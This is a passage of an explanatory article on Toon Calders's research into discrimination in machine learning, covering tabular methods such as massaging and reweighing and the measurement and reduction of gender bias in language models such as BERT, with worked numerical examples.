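# Toon Calders's research on discrimination, from tabular classification to language models

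## What did Calders's work of 2009 to 2013 set out to solve?

Discrimination-aware classification is a branch of machine learning about learning from unfair records. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as "hire" and "reject". It learns from past cases, each labelled, usually with a decision somebody made. If the people who made those decisions favoured men, the classifier learns that preference and applies it to new cases.

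Toon Calders, a computer scientist at the University of Antwerp, helped to found the field between 2009 and 2013. He spent most of those years at Eindhoven University of Technology, where he supervised the doctorate of Faisal Kamiran, his co-author on much of this work. A 2010 paper he wrote with Sicco Verwer later won a Test of Time Award, according to TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020). In the 2020s his group, together with Bettina Berendt's at KU Leuven, also studied gender bias in language models, but the early papers deal only with tabular data, which has one row per person and one column per attribute. One column holds the sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as gender or ethnicity on which decisions should not depend.

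*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives the example of an employment bureau that wants to partly automate how it matches candidates to jobs. Its records count a match as successful if the company hired the candidate. For senior board positions, companies systematically favoured white men, so a model that fits the records well will do the same. The task is to use such records to train a classifier that is as accurate as possible but whose decisions do not depend on the sensitive attribute.

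### The discrimination score

To check whether a classifier meets that demand, the papers use the discrimination score, which is the share of positive decisions in the favoured group minus the share in the disadvantaged group. If a company hires 30 of 50 male applicants and 10 of 50 female applicants, the score is 30/50 − 10/50 = 0.4, or 40%. One can compute the score for both the recorded labels and a classifier's decisions about new people to see how much of the discrimination in the data ends up in the decisions.

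Kamiran and Calders chose the difference between two proportions because a standard statistical test examines it too. The test only shows whether a gap exists, while the difference gives its size. They conceded that one could argue equally well for a ratio or a measure from information theory.

### Why deleting the column fails

The obvious remedy is to delete the sensitive attribute, such as gender, before training. Kamiran and Calders tried this on four datasets with decision trees, which classify people through a series of tests on their attributes. In the two census datasets, the sensitive attribute was gender. The percentages are the trees' discrimination scores.

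| Dataset | Column kept | Column deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German credit | 11.09% | 9.32% |
| Census income (US) | 16.48% | 16.65% |
| Communities and crimes (US) | 40.14% | 38.07% |
| Dutch 2001 census | 34.91% | 17.92% |

Removing the sensitive attribute halved the discrimination score on the Dutch census but barely changed it on the other datasets, because other features, called proxies, can still reveal the attribute. In the German data, the rating of loan applicants correlates with their age. Home ownership is a good predictor of age, as Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy point out in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models* (2013), a chapter in a Springer book that Calders co-edited. The papers call this effect redlining, after the practice of drawing a red line on a map around districts where banks would not invest.

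Deleting the proxies as well can remove useful information. A postcode that reveals ethnicity may also indicate house prices, which a lender has a fair reason to consider. Kamiran and Calders used this wider deletion as their baseline. As they removed the attributes most correlated with the sensitive one, one by one, both discrimination and accuracy fell. Almost all of their own methods gave a better trade-off between the two.

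Labels in hiring records are often unsound, and a classifier can rediscover the discrimination in them through proxies. Proxies would be less of a worry if the labels were sound. In *Unfair you say?*, a keynote talk, Calders (2024) uses the term label bias for recorded outcomes that differ from the ones people deserved, as when a racist recruiter turns down good workers. He separates this from selection bias, where the people in the data do not represent the population. His example of selection bias is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on anonymous tips that may have over-represented groups already facing discrimination.

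Label bias makes classifiers hard to evaluate. If some labels are wrong, a classifier can lose measured accuracy by predicting the correct label. Kamiran and Calders therefore called it debatable to insist on high accuracy in such cases. They still used accuracy as their measure, because any alternative requires guessing which labels are wrong, and the evaluation would then favour methods based on the same guess.

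A classifier can also be unlawful even when the labels are correct. A bank can't observe whether a borrower's family could help with the mortgage after a job loss. If family support correlates with ethnicity, using ethnicity improves the bank's predictions, but it is still illegal. Kamiran and Calders cite the Australian Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which forbids unfavourable treatment based on a person's sex or on a characteristic that generally goes with it, so deleting the sex column would not satisfy the Act. They also cite the European Court of Justice, which ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, although the accident records supported the lower price.

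### Repairing the training data

Kamiran and Calders's main answer was to clean the records first and then train any ordinary classifier on the result. Their method called massaging changes labels. It first trains a provisional classifier, which may well discriminate, and uses it only to rank people by their estimated chance of a positive label. It then promotes the highest-ranked rejected members of the disadvantaged group and demotes the same number of the lowest-ranked accepted members of the favoured group. The number of pairs to change is

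M = score × (size of group 1) × (size of group 2) / (total),

which for the company above is 0.4 × 50 × 50 / 100 = 10. Ten rejected women become "hired" and ten hired men become "rejected". Each group now has 20 hires out of 50, a rate of 40%, and the total number of hires is still 40.

The borderline cases were chosen partly because relabelling them should disturb the classifier least. The choice also reflects an account of how discrimination works, which a 2011 paper by Calders and two co-authors (below) spells out. In that account, a decision-maker scores a candidate on merit, then adds a bit for men or subtracts a bit for women. This adjustment changes the outcome only for people near the threshold, so their labels are the ones to distrust.

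Rewriting the historical record is rather intrusive, as Kamiran and Calders admitted, and their second method, reweighing, leaves every label alone. It makes some records count for more in training. Each combination of group and label gets the weight

W = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label),

the share of people one would expect in that cell if group and label were independent, divided by the share actually there.

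| Cell | People | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hired women | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 20 |
| Rejected women | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Hired men | 30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Rejected men | 20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 30 |

The weighted hiring rate is again 20 out of 50 in both groups, or 40%. For learning algorithms that can't handle weights, Kamiran and Calders drew a new sample in the same proportions. In the version they called preferential sampling, the records that they duplicated or dropped were, once more, the borderline ones. All of these methods use the sensitive attribute during training only, and the finished classifier never needs to see it. (Massaging and reweighing have had a long life: researchers were still retesting them in 2025 and 2026.)

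But a classifier trained on data cleaned of discrimination can still discriminate. Kamiran and colleagues list this as the main weakness of the approach, and they describe two alternatives for decision trees. One changes how the tree grows, by penalising questions that separate men from women. On its own this did not reduce discrimination much, which surprised them. The other flips the decision at some end points of a finished tree, choosing those where discrimination falls most for the least loss of accuracy. It reduced the discrimination score to 0%, but it works only for decision trees.

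### Three naive Bayes methods and a hidden fair label

Calders and Verwer, in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010), worked with one type of classifier, naive Bayes. It estimates how common each class is and how common each attribute value is within that class, then multiplies these probabilities. It is called "naive" because it treats the attributes as independent of one another within each class.

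Their first method adjusts the probability of a positive decision for each group. It classifies the training data and computes the discrimination score of the result. If the score is above zero, the method slightly raises the disadvantaged group's probability when the classifier makes fewer positive decisions than the records contain, and slightly lowers the favoured group's probability otherwise. It then classifies everyone again and repeats the process until the score reaches zero.

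The second method trains one model on the men and another on the women, and balances the two with the same loop. Within the women's model an attribute can't gain influence merely by indicating gender, since everyone there is a woman. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, found that this method traded accuracy for fairness better than later classifiers with explicit fairness constraints. They attributed this to the loop checking the classifier's actual decisions, whereas the later classifiers equalised the probabilities inside the model. A model that gives every man a 51% chance and every woman a 49% chance looks almost fair on average, but with a cut-off at 50% it accepts all the men and none of the women. When Kamishima and colleagues changed two of the later methods to equalise actual decisions, both became much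 fairer.

The third method adds a latent variable, a quantity not recorded in the data, to stand for the label each person would have received without discrimination. The model assumes that this hidden label is independent of gender and that discrimination then turned it into the recorded one. In the running example, if 20 people in each group deserved the job, the simplest explanation is that the company rejected 10 deserving women and hired 10 undeserving men. Nobody knows which ones, so an algorithm called expectation maximisation estimates the hidden labels from the current probabilities, then re-estimates the probabilities from those labels, repeating both steps until the fit to the data stops improving. The classifier then predicts the hidden label for new applicants. Verwer and Calders (2013), in *Introducing Positive Discrimination in Predictive Models*, describe this as reverse-engineering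 the decisions.

Without further restrictions, the model's hidden label need not represent "what people deserved". *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck, 2020), which introduces a successor to this model, shows that many different hidden labels fit the same data equally well, including ones unrelated to anything in it. The successor therefore assumes that the recorded label depends only on the hidden label and the group. A recruiter who discriminated only against older women would break that assumption.

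They also object to the naive assumption that the attributes are independent, because a guarantee of fairness holds only if the model describes the population correctly. In their small example, a classifier's average prediction is 0.65 for one group and 0.52 for the other. Someone who wrongly assumed that its one input attribute was evenly spread in both groups would compute 0.55 for each and declare the classifier fair. Choi and colleagues did recover the fair labels in artificial data, where they had added the bias themselves, but real records come with no known fair labels to check against.

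### Explainable differences

The work described so far aims for a score of zero. That target assumes that the whole gap between the groups is discrimination, which is often false. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders set out to split the gap into a part that a legitimate attribute explains and a part that they called bad discrimination.

Calders and his co-authors give the example of an imaginary university with two programmes, medicine and computer science, and 1,000 applicants of each sex. Medicine is harder to get into, and 80% of the women apply there, compared with 20% of the men. Medicine admits 15% of its female applicants and 25% of its male applicants, while computer science admits 35% and 45%. Overall, the university accepts 19% of the women and 41% of the men. The discrimination score is the difference between these two rates, 22 percentage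 points.

Žliobaitė and colleagues found the explainable part by calculating what would have happened if each programme had accepted men and women at the same rate. They took the average of each programme's male and female acceptance rates as the fair rate, which gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates the university would have accepted 24% of the women (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40%) and 36% of the men. So 12 points of the 22-point gap come from the choice of programme, and the remaining 10 are bad discrimination. A method that removed the whole gap would discriminate against men.

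The simple average gives medicine a fair acceptance rate of 20%. Its actual overall rate was 17%, because most of its applicants were women and the university marked women down. Using 17% as the fair rate would have replaced discrimination against women with discrimination against the programme they prefer. Once the fair rates are set, a local version of massaging relabels borderline cases within each programme separately.

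The weak point is the choice of the explanatory attribute, which, as Žliobaitė and colleagues acknowledge, has to come from the law or an expert in the field. In the US census data, an attribute called "relationship" statistically explains much of the income gap between men and women, but its values include "husband" and "wife", so it also encodes gender. The data alone are not enough to distinguish a legitimate explanation from a proxy.

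### The price in accuracy

Kamiran and Calders proved that, for a classifier that reproduces the records perfectly, accuracy falls linearly as discrimination is reduced. If the total number of positive decisions has to stay the same, the loss of accuracy is twice the product of the two groups' shares of the population, times the reduction in the discrimination score. For the company above, that is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The classifier would have to depart from the recruiters' decisions in 20 cases out of 100, the same 20 whose labels massaging changes.

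Real classifiers can reduce discrimination with less loss of accuracy than a linear trade-off implies, because they can first change the predictions that are least certain. Kamiran and Calders combined preferential sampling with a decision tree to predict whether people in the US census data earn more than $50,000 a year. The discrimination score fell from 16.48% to 3.32%, and accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. They called losses of this kind modest, which seems right, though their baseline accuracy on this dataset was already 76.3%, so the tree lost nearly a fifth of its advantage over the baseline.

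How much the lost accuracy matters depends on whether the labels are biased. In the mortgage case, the bank does predict worse. Where recruiters discriminated, some of the "errors" correct biased labels but are still counted as errors in testing. More than a decade later, Calders closed his keynote with a different goal, "maximizing accuracy in a fair world", though nobody has recorded the labels for such a world.

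### From tables to text

Although the systems are different, six concerns from these papers recur in the work on language models: proxies that remain after the sensitive attribute is deleted, untrustworthy labels, repairing the training data, judging a system by its decisions, anti-discrimination law as the motive, and the trade-off between accuracy and reducing discrimination.

A pretrained language model has learned from a large general collection of text before anyone adapts it to a task. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned largely by filling in missing words. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on labelled examples of one task, such as a few thousand CVs marked "invite" or "reject". Discrimination can therefore enter through both the general text and the task's labels. The model represents each word or sentence as an embedding, a vector of numbers. Words that occur in similar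 contexts tend to get similar vectors, so "nurse" may lie closer to "she" than to "he" without anyone having decided that it should.

This gives researchers two places to look for bias. Intrinsic bias is stereotyped associations inside the pretrained model, which they measure before using the model for anything. Extrinsic bias is unequal treatment of groups in the adapted model's output, and it is more similar to what Calders measured in the census data.

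A text also has no column for gender. A CV may contain "she", a first name, a spell in a women's football team, a maternity leave, or a turn of phrase that men use less often. Deleting the pronouns leaves the other signs of gender, and deleting them all would remove much of what the employer has reason to read. The discrimination score still compares two groups, so someone must first decide for each text whose gender counts and what it is.

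## Do bias scores for language models agree, and do they predict unfair decisions?

Intrinsic bias is much easier to measure than extrinsic bias. It requires only the pretrained model and some lists of words, while extrinsic bias requires a task, labelled examples and the gender of the people in them. But an intrinsic score is useful as a warning of discrimination only if different scores identify the same models as biased and those models go on to make unfair decisions. Calders's group in Antwerp and Berendt's in Leuven tested both assumptions in two joint papers, published in 2022 and 2023.

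The first authors, Ewoenam Tokpo and Pieter Delobelle, were doctoral students. Tokpo worked under Calders in Antwerp, according to the University of Antwerp's list of projects, and Delobelle worked at KU Leuven. The Flemish government's AI research programme funded them both. Delobelle's 2023 thesis, *Towards Fairer Foundation Models*, also presents a series of Dutch language models and a method for reducing gender stereotypes. The *Bettina Berendt* page on researchportal.be lists the thesis under Delobelle, Berendt and Luc De Raedt, another Leuven computer scientist, so Berendt and De Raedt probably supervised it.

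Berendt had worked on discrimination in data mining before. In *Better decision support through exploratory discrimination-aware data mining* (2014), Berendt and Sören Preibusch argued that it isn't enough to bar software from using a fixed list of features. This fits what Kamiran and Calders found when they deleted columns. Berendt and Preibusch's later paper, *Toward Accountable Discrimination-Aware Data Mining*, adds that discrimination typically arises from human and machine reasoning together, so formal methods alone can't solve the problem.

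### Two scores for the same stereotype

Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, surveyed the bias scores in use and tested several against each other. Two of these, SEAT and LPBS, are also central to the 2023 paper.

SEAT, the Sentence Embedding Association Test, compares embeddings. It needs a list of female words ("she", "woman"), a list of male words ("he", "man"), and a list of words stereotypically linked with each sex, such as "nurse" and "engineer". The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each stereotype word x,

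s(x) = (mean cosine of x with the female words) − (mean cosine of x with the male words),

and the score is the sum of s(x) over the female stereotypes minus the sum over the male ones. Suppose "nurse" has a mean cosine of 0.50 with the female words and 0.40 with the male ones, while "engineer" has 0.42 and 0.47. Then s is 0.10 for "nurse" and −0.05 for "engineer", and the score for this pair is 0.15.

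In BERT, a word's embedding depends on the sentence around it. SEAT therefore puts each word into a template, such as "This is the ___", and its original version uses the embedding of the whole sentence.

LPBS, the Log Probability Bias Score, uses the model's guesses for a missing word. In "___ is a doctor", BERT gives "he" a probability of 62% and "she" 32%. Some of that gap may have nothing to do with doctors, because BERT expects "he" more often anyway. LPBS corrects for this by dividing by the word's prior probability, which is how likely the model finds it when the profession is blank as well:

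association(w, x) = log( P(w | x) / P(w) ).

The bias is the difference between the associations of "he" and "she". If the prior probabilities were 60% and 30%, "doctor" would have raised "he" by a factor of 1.03 and "she" by 1.07, and LPBS would show a slight lean towards women.

### Neutral sentences that aren't neutral

Researchers choose SEAT's templates to be "semantically bleached", meaning that they add no content. To test this, Delobelle and colleagues used one model, the smaller standard BERT, and drew 20 random subsets of professions, each with ten stereotypically male and ten stereotypically female ones. Some subsets should be more stereotyped than others, and two valid measurements should roughly agree on which ones.

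Bias scores from similar templates often disagreed. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" contain the same words, but their scores had a correlation of −0.07. Between "The ___ is a person" and "It is the ___" the correlation was −0.48, so subsets that looked more biased with one template tended to look less biased with the other. Delobelle and colleagues also compared the words BERT predicted for the blank in different templates. Its predictions for one supposedly neutral template differed more from those for "This is the ___" than its predictions for a non-neutral control, a sentence about a nurse "with superior technical skills", did.

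Using the embedding of the profession rather than that of the whole sentence improved agreement a lot, with correlations of up to 0.97. Some of the inconsistency therefore came from a poor choice of embedding, which researchers can avoid.

### Five models are too few

Delobelle and colleagues compared the scores on five pretrained models: two sizes of BERT, a multilingual BERT, a smaller model distilled from BERT, and RoBERTa, which has a similar design but was trained on more text. They computed intrinsic scores for each model, then fine-tuned the models and measured extrinsic bias. One extrinsic measure used Bias-in-Bios, a collection of online biographies from which a model predicts each person's profession. The others tested whether a model links "he" or "she" to the right person in sentences about, say, a janitor and an accountant.

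Three embedding-based scores, all built on the same formula, correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.89, but LPBS correlated negatively with all three. Delobelle and colleagues also looked for a link between bias scores and unfair decisions, and reported "no tangible evidence of intrinsic bias relating to extrinsic bias".

That wording is accurate, but an experiment with only five models was very unlikely to find such evidence. With five data points, a correlation must be at least about 0.88 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. One embedding-based score, a variant of SEAT by Yi Chern Tan and Elisa Celis, correlated strongly with the gender gap on the biographies, at about −0.80. But the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.99 to 0.28, so the result is compatible with both an almost perfect negative correlation and no correlation. Four of the five models are also versions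 of BERT, so they provide less information than five unrelated models would.

The minus sign is also odd. Delobelle and colleagues called it expected because the gap on the biographies grows with bias, but SEAT scores normally grow with bias too. Unless one of the scales was reversed, the models with more stereotyped embeddings treated men and women more equally.

Their main advice doesn't depend on these correlations. They urged practitioners to test fairness on downstream tasks (the tasks someone fine-tunes the model for), "since this is where actual resource allocations happen", and warned that people might use a good intrinsic score as proof that a model is unbiased. They were less clear about which intrinsic scores to use. In the abstract they recommend avoiding embedding-based scores, but in the conclusion they recommend Tan and Celis's variant alongside a score such as LPBS.

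Delobelle and colleagues remark that demographic parity, which requires Calders's discrimination score to be zero, is "not directly applicable" to tasks with natural language. In Bias-in-Bios, for example, if most of the nurses are women, a model that gets every profession right will predict "nurse" for a larger share of women than of men, so its discrimination score will be far from zero. It makes more sense there to compare how often the model is right about each group.

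Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) raise a broader objection in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*. A general-purpose model may help to screen CVs, draft emails and answer questions for many different populations, and each combination of task and population can have its own fairness requirements. They recommend evaluating models in specific contexts, which is close to the advice from the researchers in Antwerp and Leuven.

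### Removing bias or hiding it

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, used a better design for finding out whether intrinsic bias matters. They altered the bias inside a model and then looked for a change in its decisions. They worked with BERT-large and ALBERT-large, a more compact relative, and tried three debiasing methods:

- Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) trains the model on text that includes copies with the gender words swapped.
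- Context-debias trains the model further until the embeddings of stereotype words are at right angles to those of gender words, with a penalty for changing the embeddings more than necessary.
- Sent-debias leaves the model as it is and edits the embeddings that come out. It compares sentences with their gender-swapped copies, finds the directions that best capture the difference, and subtracts that component from each embedding.

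The results for BERT-large were as follows. Lower is better in every column, and 50% is the ideal for probe accuracy.

| Model | SEAT (effect size) | LPBS | Probe accuracy | Probe confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.675 | 1.301 | 78% | 0.20 |
| Context-debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 62% | 0.16 |
| Sent-debias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 76% | 0.02 |
| CDA | 1.148 | 0.409 | 75% | 0.16 |

Context-debias removed most of the bias as measured by SEAT but increased it as measured by LPBS. Sent-debias had no effect on the bias measured by SEAT but removed more than half of the bias measured by LPBS. The two scores conflicted in the same way on ALBERT-large. A developer who wanted to advertise either method could pick the score that makes it look better.

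Tokpo and colleagues attribute the low LPBS of Sent-debias to the method editing only the output, after the model has already linked "nurse" with women. It therefore neutralises the gender words but not the stereotypes. This may not be the whole explanation, because Sent-debias still had the best result when they reversed the test and had the model predict the stereotype word from the gender word.

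The last two columns come from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a word's embedding whether the word is female or male. Tokpo and colleagues trained it on words with a definite gender, such as "aunt" and "king", and it was right at least 94% of the time on other such words. They then applied it to stereotype words in sentences that contained no gender words. If the embeddings contained no stereotype, the probe's predictions would match the stereotype about half the time.

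After Sent-debias it was still right 76% of the time, down from 78%, but its confidence, measured as the average distance of its predicted probabilities from 0.5, had dropped from 0.20 to 0.02. The method had made the gender signal very faint, but the signal was still mostly correct. Kamishima and colleagues found a similar problem in tabular classifiers, where tiny gaps in probability could still decide who was accepted. A classifier trained on the debiased embeddings could pick up the faint signal. Context-debias removed more of it, and so did CDA in ALBERT-large, though not in BERT-large.

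### What happened to the decisions

Tokpo and colleagues then fine-tuned the original and debiased models on two tasks. One used the seven most female and seven most male professions from Bias-in-Bios. The other, Jigsaw, was to decide whether an online comment was toxic towards the people it was about.

They measured extrinsic bias mainly by the true positive rate difference (TPRD), the gap between two groups in how often a truly positive case is predicted positive:

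TPRD = P(predicted positive | truly positive, group 1) − P(predicted positive | truly positive, group 2).

If a model recognises 90% of the male surgeons and 78% of the female ones, the TPRD for surgeons is 0.12. Unlike the discrimination score, the TPRD is based on the assumption that the recorded labels are correct. This assumption is reasonable for someone's profession but less so for toxicity, which is a matter of judgement.

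They also measured counterfactual fairness (CF) as the average change in the model's predicted probability when they swapped the gender words in a test text. Lower is again better. These are the results for BERT-large.

| Pretrained model | Training data for the task | TPRD, biographies | CF, biographies | TPRD, comments | CF, comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Unchanged | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.116 |
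| Context-debias | Unchanged | 0.140 | 0.051 | 0.047 | 0.116 |
| CDA | Unchanged | 0.132 | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.115 |
| Sent-debias | Unchanged | 0.132 | 0.007 | 0.074 | 0.069 |
| Original | Gender words deleted | 0.125 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| Original | Swapped copies added | 0.122 | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| CDA | Swapped copies added | 0.116 | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.008 |

None of the three debiasing methods significantly improved TPRD on its own. Deleting gender words and names from the task's training data, or adding gender-swapped copies to it, helped more. On the biographies, BERT-large's TPRD was lowest with both CDA in pretraining and gender-swapped copies in the task data.

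Tokpo and colleagues call the improvement from the task data significant, which seems too strong for TPRD. On the biographies, TPRD fell from 0.135 to 0.122 with swapped copies, and the error margins were 0.03 and 0.02. The effect is probably real, since TPRD fell for both models on both tasks, but it is small on the biographies. The evidence is stronger for CF, and for false alarms on the comments. With ALBERT-large, the gap between the sexes in how often the model labelled a harmless comment toxic fell from 0.115 to 0.029.

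A small gap can come with lower accuracy. The lowest TPRD on the comments, 0.011, came from ALBERT-large with Sent-debias and deleted gender words. It correctly classified only 68.5% of the comments about women, compared with 89.4% for the original model on unchanged data.

Unlike the other debiasing methods, Sent-debias greatly improved CF without any change to the task data. On the biographies, CF fell from 0.051 to 0.007. This is roughly what one would expect, because Sent-debias edits the representation of the whole sentence just before the classifier uses it, and swapping "she" for "he" should change that representation mostly in the directions the method has removed. But its TPRD hardly changed on the biographies and got worse on the comments. A model's predictions can stay nearly the same when the pronoun changes, while the model still misses a larger share of the women than of the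 men in a profession because of other things in their biographies.

Tokpo's 2024 thesis, *Assessing and mitigating bias in natural language systems*, goes further and concludes that bias in a pretrained model has "little material effect on downstream fairness". The experiments don't quite establish this. According to the probe, two of the three methods left most of the gender information in BERT-large, so unchanged decisions can't show that the information was harmless. The third method, Context-debias, provides a better test because it reduced probe accuracy to 62%, and TPRD still didn't improve. But Tokpo and colleagues suspected that its word lists were too short to cover the words that mattered in the tasks. The experiments do support the researchers' practical recommendation to combine debiasing of the pretrained model with measures aimed at the task.

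### Other studies and newer models

*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) made a larger comparison, covering 13 pretrained models of the same generation. LPBS and two embedding-based scores again disagreed. For one version of ALBERT, LPBS leaned strongly towards women, while both embedding-based scores leaned towards men. None of the scores clearly predicted which models would be unfair.

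Cabello and colleagues defined unfairness differently. They checked whether a model's guesses for a missing word matched women's guesses as often as men's, so their groups are the people who use the language, not the people a text describes. They use a thought experiment to explain why bias and this kind of unfairness need not go together. Suppose a model associates "northern" with negative sentiment, and mostly southerners use the word. Changing that association would affect how well the model handles southerners' writing but would not help people in the north.

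All these results come from small models released between 2018 and 2020, and the Belgian experiments adapted them by fine-tuning. Today's models are far larger, and people mostly adapt them by writing instructions, called prompting. This could make intrinsic bias more important, because prompting, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't change the model's weights to fit the task data.

*Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that biases in pretrained models can transfer to downstream tasks. It uses the same metrics for intrinsic and extrinsic bias, and criticises earlier studies for using different ones, since a missing correlation may then only mean that the metrics don't match. This objection applies to the five-model comparison, but less to the debiasing experiments, where the decisions themselves barely changed.

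The evidence on whether bias scores predict unfair decisions is mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews studies that found weak or negligible links after fine-tuning and others that found stronger ones with prompting or in tasks such as summarisation. Few of these studies looked at structured decisions, so the paper tests debiased language models on tabular datasets, the kind of data Calders started with. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) argues against a reliable link and notes that an intrinsic score can change without the model's behaviour changing. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) also concludes from earlier work that intrinsic tests aren't enough to understand bias in outputs.

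Because it is uncertain whether bias scores predict unfair decisions, it seems safer to test the decisions directly, as some recent studies do. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 13 models on judicial decisions. Ten showed significant bias related to the defendant's wealth, and only one showed significant bias related to the victim's age. The more accurate models were also more biased. Oskar van der Wal's Amsterdam thesis, *Taking a step back* (2026), includes a pilot study of language models in clinical decision support, in which realistic scenarios revealed problems that simplified benchmarks had missed.

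## Can biased text be corrected before a model learns from it?

Massaging and reweighing repair a table by changing its labels or weights. A text dataset can also be corrected by rewriting the texts. Tokpo and Calders built three systems for this between 2022 and 2024. The first makes a text gender-neutral, and the later two turn a text about a woman into one about a man, or vice versa.

Tokpo and Calders (2022), in *Text Style Transfer for Bias Mitigation using Masked Language Modeling*, gave two reasons for rewriting biased text. Rewriting can clean text before a model trains on it and, more directly in their view, make texts such as job advertisements fairer to their readers. In a 2011 study by Danielle Gaucher, Justin Friesen and Aaron Kay, wording an advertisement to favour one gender made the job considerably less appealing to the other, whatever the job's gender stereotype. *Linguistic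 Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that "agentic" vocabulary, the language of drive and independence, also disadvantaged women when language models rated how well a job suited a candidate.

### From "mothers" to "parents"

Tokpo and Calders's example is the sentence "The event was kid-friendly for all the mothers working in the company", which should end up with "parents" in place of "mothers". Large collections of biased sentences paired with neutral versions are hard to come by, so their model learns from separate sets of biased and neutral text. Earlier systems that worked this way deleted the gendered word and guessed a replacement from the rest of the sentence. That can produce "all the children working in the company", which is neutral but wrong. The 2022 model therefore keeps some information about the deleted word. It works in four steps:

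1. A BERT classifier, fine-tuned to tell biased text from neutral text, judges the sentence. LIME, a tool for explaining classifiers, then imitates the classifier's behaviour around this one sentence with a simple linear model, which gives each word a weight. "Mothers" gets a high weight, so the system replaces it with a blank.
2. A second BERT model, trained to fill gaps in neutral text, produces an embedding for the missing word. It sees only the rest of the sentence, so "children" is still a candidate.
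3. A third BERT model reads the original sentence, including "mothers", and compresses it into one vector. Its training rewards it for staying close to the vector an ordinary encoder would give, which preserves the meaning, and for getting a bias detector to classify the vector as neutral. Ideally the vector still indicates parenthood but no longer indicates women.
4. A decoder averages this vector with the embedding of the blank and predicts a word, here "parents". It learns from neutral text only, with a penalty if a classifier finds the finished sentence biased.

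Tokpo and Calders tested the model on Jigsaw, the collection of online comments. A separate classifier judged 88.1% of the rewritten comments neutral, and their perplexity was 76.8. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower means more fluent. DeleteOnly, a simpler method, removes the biased words and generates a sentence from what remains. The classifier judged 92.3% of its output neutral, but the perplexity was 363.6. The new model balanced neutrality and fluency better, though its rewritten comments were still less fluent than the originals, which had a perplexity of 12.5.

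The 88.1% depends on a classifier that Tokpo and Calders report in the preprint to be 85% accurate. In one of their sample outputs, "I hope the man learned his lesson" becomes "I hope the driver learned his lesson", which still contains "his".

A high score also doesn't guarantee that the rewritten comments make sense. When the researchers removed the third step, the share of comments judged neutral rose to 93.4%, but the model replaced "women" with "muslims" in a comment about an article "disparaging women as idiots". The full model used "them", which is safer but loses the commenter's point.

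The model did worse at making women's Yelp reviews of restaurants and hotels look as if men had written them. It succeeded with 43.2% of the reviews. The competitor with the highest success rate, 68.8%, preserved the content least well. The task is harder because an author's gender shows only faintly in a review. The model changed the content along with the style when it turned "worth the extra money to stay here" into "worth the damn money to eat here". Without the third step, its success rate almost doubled, to 84.2%, mostly because it kept inserting the word "pistol".

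A bigger problem is how Tokpo and Calders defined bias. They treated a Jigsaw comment as biased if its "male" or "female" rating was at least 0.5, but in their next paper they used the same ratings to record which gender a comment was about. So the model seems to have learned to remove mentions of gender rather than bias. Tokpo and Calders acknowledged that explicit gender terms can be acceptable or even welcome, for instance in a discussion of sexism. Conversely, an advertisement can put women off without mentioning gender.

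The experiments didn't include job advertisements or human readers, and Tokpo and Calders left to future work the training of a fairer model on the rewritten text. The 2022 paper therefore shows that the rewriting works reasonably well, but it doesn't test whether the rewriting achieves either of the two aims.

### Why swapping balances the data

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) keeps the gender words and balances them. For example, if the data contains "She is a nurse", CDA adds "He is a nurse" with the same label.

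In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) sorted the professions in the Bias-in-Bios biographies into two classes, male-dominated and female-dominated. Their counts show what perfect swapping would do.

| Biographies | Women in male-labelled jobs | Men in male-labelled jobs | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before swapping | 1,936 of 10,222 (18.9%) | 8,858 of 11,277 (78.5%) | 0.60 |
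| After swapping | 10,794 of 21,499 (50.2%) | 10,794 of 21,499 (50.2%) | 0 |

After swapping, the women's biographies consist of the 10,222 originals and 11,277 rewritten from men's biographies. Of these, 1,936 + 8,858 = 10,794 have male-labelled jobs. The men's biographies describe the same people with the genders reversed, so the share with male-labelled jobs must be the same for both genders, and gender no longer helps a classifier predict the job.

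Massaging would need to relabel about 3,200 women and as many men to close the same gap. That would make little sense here, because the labels record people's actual professions and the new ones would be false. CDA doesn't change the labels, which is an advantage when they are correct but preserves the unfairness when they are unfair. For example, if a sexist recruiter rejected a good female applicant, her record keeps that label, and CDA adds a male copy with the same label.

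The calculation also shows why an incomplete swap is a problem. If the word list lacks "herself", the word stays in both a woman's biography and its supposedly male copy, which have the same job label. If the women whose biographies contain "herself" are typical, about 81% of the texts with that word have female-labelled jobs, the same as before the swap. The classifier can use "herself" as a proxy for gender.

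### Spinsters and mistresses of accountancy

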